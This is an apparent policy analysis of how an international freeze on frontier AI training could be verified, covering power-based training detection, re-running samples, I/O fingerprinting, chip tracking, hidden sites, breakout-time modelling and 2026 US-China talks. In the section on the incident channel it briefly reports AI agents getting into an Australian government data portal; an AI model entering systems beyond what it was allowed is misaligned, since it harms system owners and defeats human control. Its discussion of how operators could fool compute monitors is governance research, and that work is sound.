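Both of these methods learn from examples of training, and a cheat may disguise training in a way that no example covers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by frontier standards.

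The method's weak point is the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and later fail to detect it, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the software during the recording, which makes the method more intrusive than it first appears.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a building's power supply might be enough to detect training. They used simulated power data and a program that follows the one-second cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13 percent of cases, but the developer needed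 93 percent more computing to get the same result. The extra computing would deter a developer who needed every available chip, but it would hardly deter Larkfield, which has 41 times as much computing as the forbidden run requires.

In all those simulations, the hidden run also made up at least a fifth of the AI computing behind the meter. But Larkfield shares its building with other customers, some of whom may be doing small, permitted training runs, so a forbidden run on 500 chips could be very hard to pick out.

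### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can also test the customer's account of what it did. If Larkfield had declared a permitted training run, the check would go roughly like this:

1. Larkfield records the data, settings and random choices it uses, and saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals.
2. The inspectors choose an interval that Larkfield could not predict.
3. A data centre that both sides trust starts from the saved weights and repeats the work.
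4. The inspectors compare the result with the next saved copy.

This is the basic idea behind proof of training. Inspectors could check Larkfield's actual declaration in a similar way, by re-running some of the hospitals' requests and comparing the answers. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so inspectors would have to allow for small mismatches.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose Larkfield covered up the forbidden run with false records for 2.4 percent of its chip time. Checking 125 randomly chosen records of equal size would expose it with about 95 percent probability.

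Sampling works less well if the records are true but incomplete. Developers often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵. A customer could exaggerate how much it repeats and use the spare chip time for something else, and Larkfield would have to exaggerate by only a few percent.

Power readings could narrow this gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much extra computing could hide behind a given reading. Some calculations use far less energy than others, so different amounts of computing can produce the same reading. On A100 chips, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the most that could stay hidden fell to 5.9 percent in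 the best case. If that figure held for Larkfield's chips, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the hidden work could reach about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft agreement's limit.

The biggest obstacle to re-running is the need for a trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart point out that it would receive code and weights that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have to trust its chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that re-running would take one to five years to develop. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm the training without revealing its details, but Kimpson and colleagues note that existing proof-of-training methods depend on the operator's cooperation.

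### Inspectors, cameras and network recorders

Human inspectors can make up for much of what verification technology can't yet do. They could read the code that Larkfield is running, interview the provider's staff and check the wiring between the chips. Cameras would show whether anyone later removed a chip or added a cable. Reading all the code would answer most questions about Larkfield, but few companies or governments would want a rival to see it.

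*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less revealing check. A device on every cable to the outside world would calculate hashes of the data passing through, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the provider would store the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. The provider could see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so it would not have to trust their equipment.

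The device would make it hard for Larkfield to take a forbidden model out of the building, though it would not stop Larkfield from training one. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up about 200 gigabytes, and Larkfield would have to disguise all of it as hospital traffic. Larkfield might instead use the model inside the building. Re-running could catch this, because the answers would not match those of the declared model.

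Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the price of 20,000 chips. But the design relies on somebody also watching the building for hidden connections.

### Hardware limits and the Compute Pause Button

Monitoring usually finds a forbidden run after it has started. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to make such runs technically impossible or very difficult. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is one of the co-authors. Despite its name, their Compute Pause Button is a collection of controls, four of which act on hardware:

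- A FLOP cap stops the hardware from exceeding a set amount of computing.
- Offline licensing lets a chip work for a certain time or number of operations, after which a regulator has to renew the licence.
- A fixed set allows a chip to communicate quickly only with a small group of other chips.
- Model locking restricts how people can deploy a model.

The plan also includes chip registers, customer identification, export controls and limits on chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

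The proposed training limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of what Larkfield could perform. A licence that only counted operations would not enforce this limit, because an allowance large enough for 60 days of inference would also cover a forbidden training run. The licence would need some other way to tell training from inference.

Limits on communication could provide one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can easily carry text answers but not the corrections that chips exchange during ordinary training. Larkfield's chips would form about 156 groups. Working alone, one group would need 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could not finish within the lease. But in about 23 days it could pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished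 model.

A provider could set up these groups with existing network equipment, and inspectors could check them without seeing any code. This probably makes communication limits the most practical way to enforce a low limit on new models. They would interfere with some permitted work, such as generating video, and would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet with the machines synchronising only once every 38 minutes.

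Stronger controls need secure processors on or beside the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one design in which a sealed box would hold the processor and the AI chip, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Such controls are years away, and both governments would have to be confident that neither had planted a weakness in the processor.

### Switching off the chips

Suppose that by the end of the lease the inspectors have accounted for 95 percent of Larkfield's chip-hours. The remaining 5 percent is twice what a forbidden run would need, so they cannot rule one out. Unless Larkfield opened more of its records, the draft agreement would require the owner to switch off the chips.

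Cutting the power to AI chips stops them from training, and inspectors can confirm that the power is off by checking the main supply and the backup generators, and perhaps by measuring the building's heat. But hospitals using the chips would lose a service they may depend on, and shutting down a whole building could cut off unrelated customers. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against putting AI chips in the same data centres as other important computing. Cutting the power also would not undo a training run that had already finished.

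*How to Catch a GPU* is optimistic about monitoring known data centres, largely because governments can always fall back on shutting them down completely. That is technically sound, but it works only if a government is willing to do it. The paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Why clouds are harder

Customer privacy is a problem even for Larkfield, which deals with a single provider and has a simple declared purpose. To re-run the hospitals' requests, it would have to send medical records to a facility under partly foreign control. It could send invented requests instead, but then inspectors would not be checking the work it actually did. Communication limits avoid most of this difficulty, which is another reason to prefer them.

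A customer could also divide its work among several providers, so that none of them saw all of it. One provider can combine information from its own data centres fairly easily, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Separate providers would have to share details about their customers, which could expose business secrets and raise antitrust concerns. The paper suggests a privacy-preserving system for sharing this information, and argues that a customer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. That argument is weaker for a low limit, because at 10²⁴ FLOP a customer would need only about 100 chips from each of ten providers for a month. If the providers were in different countries, their governments would have to share information as well.

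Some providers develop frontier models themselves. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, it is both provider and customer, so customer identification adds nothing. Google also controls the built-in sensors, so inspectors would need their own equipment. Anthropic, which rents from Google, might not want a competitor to collect detailed readings from the chips it uses.

Military and intelligence clouds would be the hardest to inspect, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read the code there. Exempting them would undermine a low limit, because even 80 exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A high limit would allow a modest exemption, but a low one would require governments to accept at least power meters and communication limits at these sites.

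Reinforcement learning is a problem everywhere, and it is likely to grow. If Larkfield really did serve the hospitals but also used their requests for reinforcement learning, its chips would spend most of their time on inference and only occasionally update the weights. Training mixed with inference in this way was among the hardest for the detectors to recognise. Comparing hashes of the weights from the first and last days would partly help, because the weights should not change if Larkfield is only serving an existing model. This would reveal changes to the declared model, but not to a second copy.

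If Larkfield declared the reinforcement learning, inspectors would still need to know which computation counts as training. Suppose it takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, 80 percent of it for generating answers and the rest for updating the model. If all of it counts, Larkfield has used four times the draft agreement's limit for a finished model, but if only the updates count, it has used 8 × 10²² FLOP and stayed within the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and notes that researchers have not produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. Negotiators could count all computation a model performs during development as training, but inspectors would then have to monitor inference as closely as training.

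## Could hidden chips and better methods defeat a freeze?

Inspectors can only check the chips they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. This gives enforcers three tasks:

- stop declared chips from doing forbidden work
- bring every new chip under control when it leaves the factory
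- find existing chips outside the system.

As a crude last resort, governments can switch off declared chips and stop production of new ones. They have no similar option for chips they cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the limit on training is lowered. They also find that the eight sets of treaty proposals they compare focus most on declared chips.

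### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15 percent of them and identified the owners of 15.7 million. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

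Both the location and the ownership figures are less certain than they appear. The 15 percent figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites and used a smaller world total of about 15 million H100-equivalents. The database has since grown, and Globaia's *The Build-out* counts 86 sites in it, only three of them Chinese. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. They show who probably bought the chips, but nobody has checked that the buyers still have them.

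Governments could count chips better than researchers who work from public sources, because they can demand sales records. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so much of the counting would involve these five companies.

A register of AI chips would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a low limit. A thousand H100s could break the draft agreement's limit in a month, and the world has about 20 million AI chips. A register that covered 99.9 percent of them would still miss about 20,000, enough for 20 sites of a thousand chips each.

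### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need an array of cooling towers, and few American commercial buildings of that size have any.

The table compares hidden sites with three limits: 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft agreement, 10²⁵ in the Compute Pause Button plan, and 10²⁷ in two other proposals. The times assume the same average speed per chip as before.

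| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |

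Satellite monitoring would be enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site small enough to escape detection would need years or decades to reach it. But that limit is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would work more like a cap than a freeze. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with a tenth of the capacity that satellites can reliably detect could exceed it in a month.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It rests on one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below that size. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site of the same size will have more computing capacity in the future.

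These figures also apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put chips near a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, where heavy, steady power use is normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### Tracking chips and asking people

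The chip tracking in the draft agreement would help by preventing anyone from adding new chips to a hidden site or replacing those that failed. The search would then mainly be for chips made before the agreement, which would wear out over several years.

A government that expects a freeze has a reason to build up a secret stock of chips before it starts. *The Closing Window* warns of this, and of smuggled chips that leave no formal records. It suggests that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing in the cloud instead. Cloud computing makes it harder to check what chips are doing but much easier to find them. Governments could do this before any treaty exists.

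People are the other main source of information. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, and somebody has to buy, ship, install and power them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

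If satellites, sales records and informants each independently missed half of all hidden sites, only one site in eight would escape all three. But a capable government would try to defeat all three at once, for example by choosing an unremarkable building, buying the chips through intermediaries and vetting staff carefully. The three detection methods would probably deter most companies from running a hidden 1,000-chip site, but they could not prove that a major power had none.

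### Better training methods

A hidden run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would not be a disaster in itself, since developers had already trained dozens of models of that size by mid-2025. The bigger worry is that after a few more years of research, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model. The drafters of the agreement cited a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, but *The Closing Window* gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

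This range covers very different futures. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. A hidden site with 1,000 chips performs about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so methods would have to become 79 times as efficient before it could train the model in that time. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, this takes ln 79 ÷ ln r years:

- about 13 months if r is 60
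- about 4 years if r is 3
- about 11 years if a freeze slowed r to 1.5.

A hidden site might not benefit this much. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important advances help by different amounts at small and large scales. If they help large runs more, estimates of progress at the frontier will overstate what a small site can do. But even at the low end of the range, a limit that looked safe at the start of a freeze would not stay safe for decades unless governments also slowed research.

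### Turning small sites into a large one

Distributed training could make the size of each site less important. It lets each site train by itself for a while before combining its results with those of the others.

If a site had to send all 100 billion weights of a model every 38 minutes, as often as INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised, it would transmit 200 gigabytes each time. That averages about 0.7 gigabits a second, which a commercial fibre connection can carry.

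Five clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the draft agreement, could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. The run would be illegal, but each cluster would look legal by itself. In principle, 100 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 100,000, with some loss of efficiency.

*The Closing Window* discusses several responses. Governments could lower the 16-chip limit, but then they would have to track even more small owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent evader might disguise them. Limiting the memory in each unmonitored cluster looks more practical. In the simplest kind of distributed training, every site holds the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and training commonly uses about 16 bytes per weight, so the model could have at most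 80 billion weights. A lower memory limit would reduce that maximum. Developers might get around it by splitting one model across several sites, but they would then have to send more data between them.

### Using more computing at inference

A hidden site could also be dangerous without training anything. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they would just fit on 16 H100s. A site with 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies, each working on many tasks at once. If a future model of this size could do AI research, the site could produce better training methods with very few people.

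A cheater could also have an existing model use more computing power on each problem, but *The Closing Window* points out that this might not help much. If dangerous performance requires an enormous amount of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching most of those. If a few dozen chips are enough, hidden sites could supply it too. Nobody knows in advance which will be true of the next generation of models.

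### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make a freeze harder or impossible and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are political. The table shows the technical ones.

| How hard to reverse | Development |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI or more powerful uses of inference; the training, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model |
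| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or new production; advances in distributed training; a failure of research restrictions |
| Reversible | Successful cheating against hardware monitors |

These ratings are judgements, but most are easy to defend. Inspectors who discover that a monitor has failed can replace it or switch off the chips, but nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A dangerous model is nearly as hard to get rid of, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The rating for distributed training is more surprising, since distributed training also consists of published methods. The rating may be lower because governments could still respond with tighter limits on small clusters.

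The ratings suggest that timing matters more for research than for inspection equipment. Governments that start a freeze with poor monitors can improve them later, but if they wait until a small site can train a dangerous model, a stricter limit will not help much. Like the drafters of the agreement, *The Closing Window* recommends acting early because nobody knows when that will happen.

### Can inspectors check research?

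*The Closing Window* argues that a freeze lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Scher, who works at the institute that produced both that paper and the draft agreement, examines whether countries could verify such restrictions. He is less confident about this part of the plan than his affiliation might suggest.

The main difficulty is that early experiments are small. Researchers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, less than half the 16-chip limit, to develop about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two frontier models of 2024. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful.

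Scher lists 28 possible measures. He considers automated checks the best way to monitor companies that have declared themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full time, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978.

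The most useful way to deal with secret projects may be to inspect the code for training runs on declared clusters and look for methods that nobody knew before the freeze. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on eight chips, but it could not use the method on a large declared cluster without exposing it, so inspectors would not have to find the laboratory. The check fails if the laboratory has a large hidden cluster of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

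Scher also proposes international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right, so governments may hesitate to use a similar one against a major power.

Criminal penalties might slow research more than inspections would. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and the rate of progress fell in proportion, a 3-fold annual improvement would become about 1.12-fold, and a 60-fold one about 1.5-fold. The 1,000-chip site in the earlier example would then have to wait 11 to 40 years.

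This is probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers could include some of the best, and AI systems could do much of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. Interviews and whistleblowers would then be less useful for detecting a secret project, which would need chips and a capable model but hardly any researchers. Research limits could still slow progress in universities and known companies, which do most AI research today, but verifying that another government has no secret programme would be much harder.

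### Breakout time

A freeze can survive some cheating if other countries have time to respond. Breakout time is how long a country that starts cheating needs to reach a level the agreement was meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

The economist Li Gan applies this idea to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

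1. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader.
2. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it. Suppose G is the gap between them, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and learning closes a share δ of the gap each month. With a constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, this takes 12 months.
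3. Now both countries stop. Their models stay the same, but their computing doubles every six months. If the follower begins to cheat a year into the pause, it has more chips to do it with and catches up in 8.61 months. After two years, it needs only 5.74.
4. Monitoring finds evidence of cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of catching a cheater within w months is therefore 1 − e^(−mw).
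5. Gan gives each outcome a value. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the leader catches the follower, it restarts its own programme and the race begins. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, which requires mw to be at least 0.383.
6. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, which limits m to 0.0556. The countries therefore need at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months to catch a cheater.

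Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the follower would need less than 6.89 months to catch up. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The next table shows how this date changes under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
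| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never holds |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, that schedule sets the 31.8-month limit, because after that point the leader would resume training before a cheater could catch up.

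### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he acknowledges that there is no evidence for some of the most important ones. The result about equal computing is worrying because it suggests a freeze would get harder to maintain as China caught up in chips.

Gan's standard for monitoring is also lower than many governments would accept. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a country that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. If governments insisted on a 90 percent chance of detection, m would have to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause, when they have 12 months to catch a cheater. Monitoring would then cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

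The model may exaggerate the reward for cheating, though. It assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by passing the other's frozen AI models. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts and still reaches the model's final milestone first. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example in a military crisis.

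The length of a workable agreement changes a lot when Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his underlying scenario. With a 75 percent risk at full speed, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would think a race too dangerous to restart even after catching a cheater, and the follower would know this. With a 25 percent risk, cooperation ends almost immediately. The month 18.9 figure is therefore not a forecast. Gan's more general finding, that growing stocks of chips shorten the time to respond, depends much less on these assumptions.

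### Would halting chip production stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing grows. He does not simulate a halt to chip production, but if the stock of chips stayed the same, the follower would need as long to catch up in the third year as on the first day. It would probably need more than 12 months, since halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the figure to 13.3 months. On Gan's other assumptions, the agreement would then have no expiry date.

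But the model leaves out better methods discovered during the pause. If methods improved threefold a year, that would be roughly like doubling the number of chips every 7.6 months, not much slower than the six-month doubling Gan assumes. If chip factories kept working too, effective computing would double about every 3.3 months, which is close to the case in which cooperation ends in month 10.9.

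Halting chip production would therefore give governments much more time only if research slowed too. The halt would also have to cover Chinese factories. If it stopped only TSMC and its customers, China's computing power would grow while the leader's stood still.

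## Would the United States and China agree?

The United States and its allies could stop most of the world's AI chip factories without China's help, but not China's own. A freeze therefore needs the consent of both governments. Neither the published terms of their September 2026 agreement on AI nor China's official account of their November summit mentions a freeze.

The official statements from Washington and Beijing described below cover talks, warnings about accidents, human control of weapons and voluntary controls inside companies. They contain no limit on training, no date for stopping and no inspections. A government may still have proposed a freeze, either privately through diplomats or in one of the more than 1,500 written submissions the United Nations received before its July conference on AI.

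### What the two governments agreed in the autumn

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached the September agreement at a summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The texts set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI. The Trump administration uses this name for AI in general, so its Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to forbid. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

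An exchange of views does not commit either country to act. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave slightly more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such comparisons could be useful groundwork for a freeze triggered by test results.

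The incident channel has a narrower purpose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who represents each side. Even a well-designed channel would not enforce a freeze, because a government that was cheating would be unlikely to report itself.

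Trump and Xi apparently went further on military AI when they met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions, but it reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

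Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, but it comes from his description of a conversation, and a freeze would need a written limit.

The wider Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit produced even less on AI. China had sought tangible results on AI, trade and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). On AI, the leaders' 23-point text only praises the forum's efforts to advance discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration about nuclear risks and other matters, but Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

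### Washington's position

Trump rejected the companies' September calls for a slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

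He sounded more flexible after the Shenzhen summit. Frudd quotes him as saying he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Yet at the summit he had vowed to oppose what he called globalist efforts to regulate AI, according to Head Topics' *APEC Summit 2026* (2026).

These statements are compatible if Trump is willing to negotiate modest rules with Xi but does not want an international body to set them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues might get around this objection, because the United States would hold a veto in the body that runs it, but his condition about money would be harder to meet.

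The administration's main agreement with AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. It proposes internal safety controls, external audits and continuous monitoring of models during training and deployment, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026). It does not legally compel the companies to comply.

US officials and the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

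None of these steps limits the size of a training run. An auditor who monitors models during training could help verify a limit later, if the companies granted enough access. But American companies would choose and pay the auditors, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust them.

Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials would get access only after the developer had trained the model.

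Ten days later the administration acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers, as Fudan University recounts. This is good evidence that Washington can stop the use of a model within days when it invokes national security. But the order was meant to keep the models away from foreigners, and it did not address training.

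The armed forces are also adopting more AI. In May the Defense Department announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks, and in September its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Each new military use gives the government another reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

### Does Washington want a two-year lead before it negotiates?

The claim that it does comes from Mahmood's November column in the Pakistani newspaper *The Express Tribune*. The column attributes the view to American policymakers but names no official, document or meeting. Its subheading presents this as what "Washington" wants. Without a better source, the claim is safer to read as a description of what some American hawks favour.

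The administration opened a dialogue with Beijing without waiting for a longer lead, which does not fit the claim very well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the existing lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chan also considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so officials could still be waiting for a longer lead before they negotiate anything binding.

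According to Mahmood, the hawks think that closing loopholes in export controls would widen America's lead until China preferred a deal now to a worse one later. One problem with this plan is time. Mahmood puts the present lead at 6 to 12 months, and ChinaTalk estimated that it would be only 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. Any further increase would have to come mainly from chip controls. Even if those added a month to the lead every quarter, going from 12 months to 24 would take three years, and Anthropic warned in June that AI systems might be improving themselves within two years.

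A longer American lead could also make Washington less willing to stop. Even though China might become more eager for a deal, the United States would have more to lose from one.

### Beijing's position

Neither China's September text nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting says whether development should slow down. The clearest Chinese objections to the companies' calls came from scholars such as Gong Ke, who wants evidence and market forces to set the pace. His view may be close to the government's, but it is not an official reply.

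China has put more effort into building its own institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, tentatively based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for international cooperation that covers computing, open ecosystems and security governance. These proposals are mostly about spreading AI to more countries. Governments that join the organisation hoping to get better AI may not want it to administer a freeze.

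Beijing has its own reasons to fear AI. According to Mahmood, China's intelligence chief has warned that AI seriously threatens Communist Party rule and political stability. A government with that fear might accept limits on systems that nobody can control, as long as it did not think the limits were an American trick.

Suspicion of American motives is prominent in the Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's June proposal for a pause. The analysis cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. It adds that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether a pause promoted by Anthropic would bind American intelligence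 agencies.

The Fudan scholars also argue that AI would pass through several generations while governments negotiated. This is a strong objection to a treaty that names particular models or abilities. A limit in FLOP would be easier to keep up to date, although better training methods would gradually make it less strict.

China has explicitly objected to American chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. According to Head Topics, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

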